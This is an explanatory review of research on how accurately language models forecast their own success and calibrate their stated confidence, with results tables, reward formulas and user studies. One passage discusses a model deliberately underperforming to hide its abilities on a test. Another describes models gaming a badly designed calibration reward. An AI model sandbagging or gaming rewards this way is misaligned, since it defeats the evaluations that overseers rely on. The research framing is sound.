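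*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared one large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones that can run on an ordinary computer. The models had to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing code. Each model read the instructions and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. It then tried each task up to 32 times, so the researchers could compare its forecast with a success rate instead of a single result. The study reports success rates and overconfidence, which add up to approximately the average forecast.

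| | Success rate | Overconfidence | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier benchmark** | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |
| **Harder benchmark** | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 points | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 points | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 points | 63% |

On the easier benchmark, the three models' success rates differ by 31 points but their forecasts differ by only 9. GLM-5.2 is the least overconfident because it succeeds more often, not because it makes more modest forecasts. On the harder benchmark, all three models' forecasts fell almost as much as their success rates.

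Averages can hide very bad forecasts for particular tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. On another task, it succeeded once in 32 attempts. Its forecast of 18% was reasonable, and much more accurate than its later review, which rated 31 of those attempts as successful.

Yang and colleagues had each model choose, before answering a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system, instead of giving a probability. They tested models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 mathematics questions. Without special training, every model chose to solve more questions than it got right, and some chose to solve nearly all the questions.

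A model can also choose the right number of questions but the wrong ones. After training on explanations from a stronger model, one version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and was able to solve 81.8%. But it made the right choice for only 79.0% of them, so it would have done slightly better by trying to solve everything. A version that the researchers trained by rewarding correct choices was right 87.8% of the time. (In mathematics, they counted a question as one the model could solve if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A question that the model gets right on one attempt in five has about a 67% chance of meeting this standard, so being able to solve a question does not mean solving it reliably.)

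Qwen3-4B got 69% of the mathematics questions right on its own, and a much larger model got 86% right. When the trained Qwen3-4B chose 73 questions to pass on to the larger model, the two together got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number were chosen at random.

The trained models seem to have some information, though not a great deal, about their own abilities in particular and not just about which questions are hard for language models in general. Yang and colleagues used 722 programming problems to compare the choices of two trained Qwen models with each model's own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The correlation between a model's choices and its own success rate was between 0.22 and 0.32 after they controlled for OLMoE's success rate. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 after they controlled for the model's own.

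### Decisions when failure costs money

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. Each contract was for one programming task and paid $1 for success but cost $1 for failure. A model could decline any contract and could see the results of those it had already accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. It would therefore break even on average if it accepted every contract or declined them all, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

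GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. To see how this is possible, suppose that a model can do 65% of the tasks it is more confident about and 35% of the rest, and that there are equal numbers of each. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the first group, it earns an average of 15 cents for each contract on offer:

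0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15

An overconfident model can therefore gain a lot just by becoming more cautious. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits greatly, mostly in this way. But even after failing about half the time, every model predicted that it would succeed more often than not.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, and that poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate forecasts. This fit between decisions and stated probabilities is also some evidence that the models used those probabilities, or something close to them, when deciding.

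The researchers point out that overconfidence may make some dangerous behaviour harder for current models. For example, a model trying to hide its abilities by scoring exactly 50% on a test has to predict which questions it would get right, so that it can fail the correct number on purpose. If it overestimates itself, it will score below 50%, and an examiner may notice.

### Confidence partway through a task

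In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Discrimination improved for most of the OpenAI models as they worked.

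Several of the Sonnet models regained some ability to tell their successes from their failures when they reviewed their finished work. But only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at this at the end than after their first step. This fits fairly well with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that a review of finished work is often no better than a forecast.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, for its confidence at each step of simulated household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. Before any special training, its AUROC was 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, close to chance. These scores do not necessarily show that the model was unable to judge its progress, because in a further test on the shopping tasks, the untrained model gave its confidence in the required format only 8% of the time, and Hathidara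 counted missing answers as 50%.

After training, the three figures rose to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. However, a simple formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Researchers who want to show that an agent can judge its own progress should therefore check that its confidence does not merely track how long it has been working. When Hathidara corrected for this, the trained model still did better than chance. Further tests on live tasks showed that it had mainly learned to recognize, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell successful attempts at a task from unsuccessful attempts at the same task.

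### Whether more capable models judge themselves better

Several of these results suggest that self-knowledge improves with general ability. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in a generation always had a better Brier score than the smaller ones. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 and 0.121 at the two higher settings. Suvarna and colleagues found that their large model was less overconfident than the small ones. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better.

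But the same experiment found no such trend for the GPT and Llama models, several of which discriminated better than most Claude models. On the SWE-bench tasks, reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse. *TCSAlgBench* found that moving GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest raised the share of accepted proofs from 15.6% to 18.1%, but raised its calibration error from 4.3 to 10.8 points.

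Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If a model predicts an 80% chance of success before every task but succeeds on only 40% of them, it is overconfident by 40 points and its Brier score is 0.40. If a new version makes the same predictions but succeeds 80% of the time, its overconfidence disappears and its Brier score falls to 0.16. The new version is better at the tasks, but its predictions still don't distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete. The results for terminal tasks look rather like this. The hypothetical model's AUROC would be 0.5 in both versions, and the evidence that real models' AUROC improves with capability is weaker.

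LifeEval avoids this problem, since the reasoning models and chat models were almost equally accurate on it, and the reasoning models were clearly better at predicting their own success. They may have lost this advantage on SWE-bench because the difficulty of a software task is not obvious in the way that the difficulty of answering within a one-year margin is.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of progress. It compared older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether text was faithful to its source, and found that the newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence. This makes the stated confidence easier to interpret, but it can still be inaccurate about how likely the model is to be right.

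The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The trends are mixed, so it is unsafe to assume that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 is better calibrated because it is more capable.

### Comparisons with people

Few studies have tested people and models on the same questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave their 200 questions to one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103.

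The volunteer's confidence was arguably more informative than Gemini's. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and always stating 70.5% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.208. The volunteer's actual score was about half that. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by always stating its own accuracy, and its actual score was only about 28% lower. But there was only one volunteer, and another might have done much worse.

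Barkan and colleagues describe two larger comparisons from 2025. Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and models about trivia and hand-drawn pictures, and found that the models' confidence was usually about as accurate as people's, or more accurate. Chenjun Xu and colleagues compared models with findings about people from earlier psychological research, and found that difficulty affected the models' calibration less than it affects people's. Both studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

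Psychologists have known of the hard-easy effect in human judgement since the 1970s, though Michael and colleagues did not test people. Barkan and colleagues add that most people are poorly calibrated but a few are very well calibrated. A model that matches the average person could therefore still be much worse than a good human forecaster.

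## Where a model's stated confidence comes from and what it tells a user

When a language model states that it is 90% confident, it produces that number the same way it produces the rest of its text. The number may reflect something about how the model reached its answer, or it may be little more than a habit of phrasing. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a number, and different methods often give different results.

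### Word probabilities, internal signals and written numbers

As a language model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The simplest measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in the answer, so three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. But this is the probability that the model would write those words, not the probability that they are true. A model might always name Canberra as the capital of Australia but write "Canberra" half the time and "the city of Canberra" the other half, so neither wording would have a probability above 0.5. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and measuring the probability that the next word is "True".

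Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a question, to predict whether its answer will be right. Users of commercial models usually can't see these numbers or the word probabilities, so they have to ask the model to give its confidence as a number.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They found that a confidence signal forms at the line break just after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a rating, and that the model later retrieves this signal to write the rating. When they copied the internal state at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal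 also explained much of the variation in ratings that word probabilities did not.

This is good evidence that the ratings reflect some evaluation of the answer. But the main experiments used short answers without written reasoning, and the evaluation was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Studies disagree about which kind of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three studies that respectively favour stated confidence, word probabilities for less common questions, and asking the same question several times to check how often the answers agree. It finds that which kind does best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

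### How training for correct answers separates them

Models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model systematically gave its favoured text too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should already have scaled them down. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated at this stage, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn rewards.

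Suppose that on many similar questions a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B a probability of 40%, and that these figures match how often each is right. If the model picks between them at random with those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding the model only for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still wrong 40% of the time.

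Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. When they trained the model Qwen3-8B with such a reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. It solved more problems but became more overconfident.

The confidence a model states can drift away from its word probabilities, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on the stated number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from a set of documents, some of which lacked the necessary information. After training for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what it would get by claiming to be certain every time. The word probabilities of the same answers were also far too high, but their AUROC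 was 0.72, so unlike the stated confidence, they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether a model has special access to its own competence

A model might have information about its own competence that nobody else has, or it might judge itself as an outsider would, from how hard a question looks and how well similar models usually do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with special access to itself should judge itself better than another model can with the same information.

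In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict which exam questions Llama would get right, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, and someone who always predicted success would have done just as well.

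Their other results more strongly support using a different model to judge a model's answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on the past results of eight models, including the much larger Llama. Its AUROC for predicting whether Llama's answers were correct was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained predictions. It also predicted the correctness of its own answers better than a copy trained only on its own results (0.867 against 0.835).

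Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found some special access. They trained probes to predict a model's success on a question from either its own internal states or another model's. Overall, the other model's states were usually about as useful. But the models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of the questions, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too. On factual questions where their results differed, a model's own states gave a consistent advantage of about 5%, but on mathematics they gave none. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have stored. Even for facts, though, the advantage came from using a researcher's probe, and the model's written confidence may not reflect the same information.

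*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) includes a test of how well models predict which subjects they will do best in. Each method's score is the correlation between its predictions and the model's actual results.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a general description of the test | 0.06 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
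| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Nearly the same subjects were hard for all the models, so there was little unique to any one model's competence that it could have special access to. Even so, someone choosing a model for a task could learn more here from other models' scores than from asking the model about itself.

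Evidence about other kinds of behaviour is mixed. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reply that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

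On competence, the evidence suggests that a model's self-assessment is mostly an outsider's forecast with a little inside information added.

### Grading that rewards guesses

The way people grade a model can make it less likely to express doubt, even if it has good information about its competence. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, admitting ignorance never scores better than guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the mark, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

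Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The model that guesses scores 64 marks to the other's 60, although it also gives 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

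*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should answer "I don't know". If the chance is 75%, the expected score is zero, and if it is 90%, the expected score is 0.6. The cautious model in the example would still score 60, but the one that guesses would score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

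The rule only helps if the model's confidence estimates are accurate. If a model put its chance of being right at 90% when it was really 60%, it would answer, because its estimate would imply an average gain of 0.6 points, but it would actually lose 0.6 on average. Training on such scores might make the model more careful, but the instruction alone would not. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer varies from user to user. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and think it matters more that the instructions state some threshold explicitly. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule because, on the tests developers care about most, models that guess would still outscore a model that did well only on a special test of honesty. *Nature* published a version of their argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

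### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the written number matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right, *p*. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is higher for better answers, so the model has no reason to give a worse one.

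On the document questions, this training reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as with the ordinary reward. The benefit was smaller on six other question sets, where the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning.

Small changes to the reward can have bad effects. If the model received only the Brier penalty, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tried this with a small model, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. They also tried doubling the penalty, which changes the expected reward to

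*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

With the doubled penalty, the expected reward is negative for any chance of success between 0 and 50%, so a model scores better by giving up than by trying a hard question. On questions about documents, training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 62.7% on the easy ones and 21.0% on the hard ones. The doubled penalty lowered these to 53.0% and 9.6%, while the single penalty gave 63.2% and 20.3%. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Some models trained with badly designed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is honest but not very useful.

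Even a well-designed reward may reduce accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues found that Damani and colleagues' method improved calibration on competition mathematics but solved fewer problems than ordinary training. Their method, which rewards the model's reasoning separately from the confidence figure it writes afterwards, reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports a trade-off when the weight on the Brier penalty changes, while *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that another method improved calibration with no loss of accuracy. The mathematical guarantee describes the best possible policy, but training may not find it. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so results may differ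 for the largest models.

Teaching a model to assess its own ability can also damage that ability. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could solve a question. Models that were shown only the correct prediction kept, on average, 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of it.

### Correcting stated confidence from a record

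Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can correct its stated confidence by recording each figure and whether the answer was right. When the model next states 90%, they replace that figure with the share of earlier 90% answers that were right. If 140 out of 200 were right, they would treat "90%" as 70%. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 63% to 76%, so the correction is fairly reliable. With 7 right out of 10, the interval would run from about 35% to 93%.

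Xiao and colleagues' trained predictor had an ECE of 0.105 on a new set of questions, and correcting it with 5% of that set reduced the ECE to 0.031. Its AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the correction changed the confidence scores but hardly changed their order. Therefore, if the original scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the corrected scores won't either. If a model is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence, the corrected figure is 63% for every answer.

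The record also has to come from questions similar to the user's. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, so one correction may not suit both. Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. A record with equal numbers of each gives an average accuracy of 77.5%, which is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones. The choice between the success rates for chemistry and for new compounds raises the same difficulty. A new version of the model may also need a new record.

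In the study of 100 open conjectures, the model solved 3 of the 8 problems for which it had forecast an 80% to 89% chance of success. If it forecasts 85% for a similar conjecture, a user should expect a chance nearer to 40%, although with only 8 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

### Doubtful answers that are probably true

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time overall. It marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and 70% of these are right. Of the answers it gives confidently, 95% are right. For 1,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

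| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The model's doubt partly defeats the user's justification for believing an answer, since a doubtful answer is six times as likely to be wrong as a confident one. It should lower the user's confidence from 90% to 70%. But someone who treated every doubtful answer as false would reject 140 true answers to avoid 60 false ones.

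The doubt is most useful for deciding what to check. A user with time to check 200 answers would find 60 errors by checking doubtful ones, but only about 20 by checking a random selection. When checking is impossible, acting on a doubtful answer is worthwhile on average if a wrong answer does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good (0.7/0.3). A doubtful answer might be good enough for choosing a film but not for choosing the dose of a drug.

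### How people read a model's confidence

Most users don't keep a record of how often a model is right, and judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when the answers came with its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

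The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence contained useful information about its accuracy that people could not get from its normal explanations.

Expressions of doubt can also affect how people use a model's answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of answers from an AI system. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

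People can also overreact to mistakes. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues found in 2023 that a few wrong answers with high stated confidence were enough to damage users' trust, which recovered very slowly. The invented model above would be right in 95% of its confident answers, but its users would soon come across some wrong ones and might stop believing the rest.
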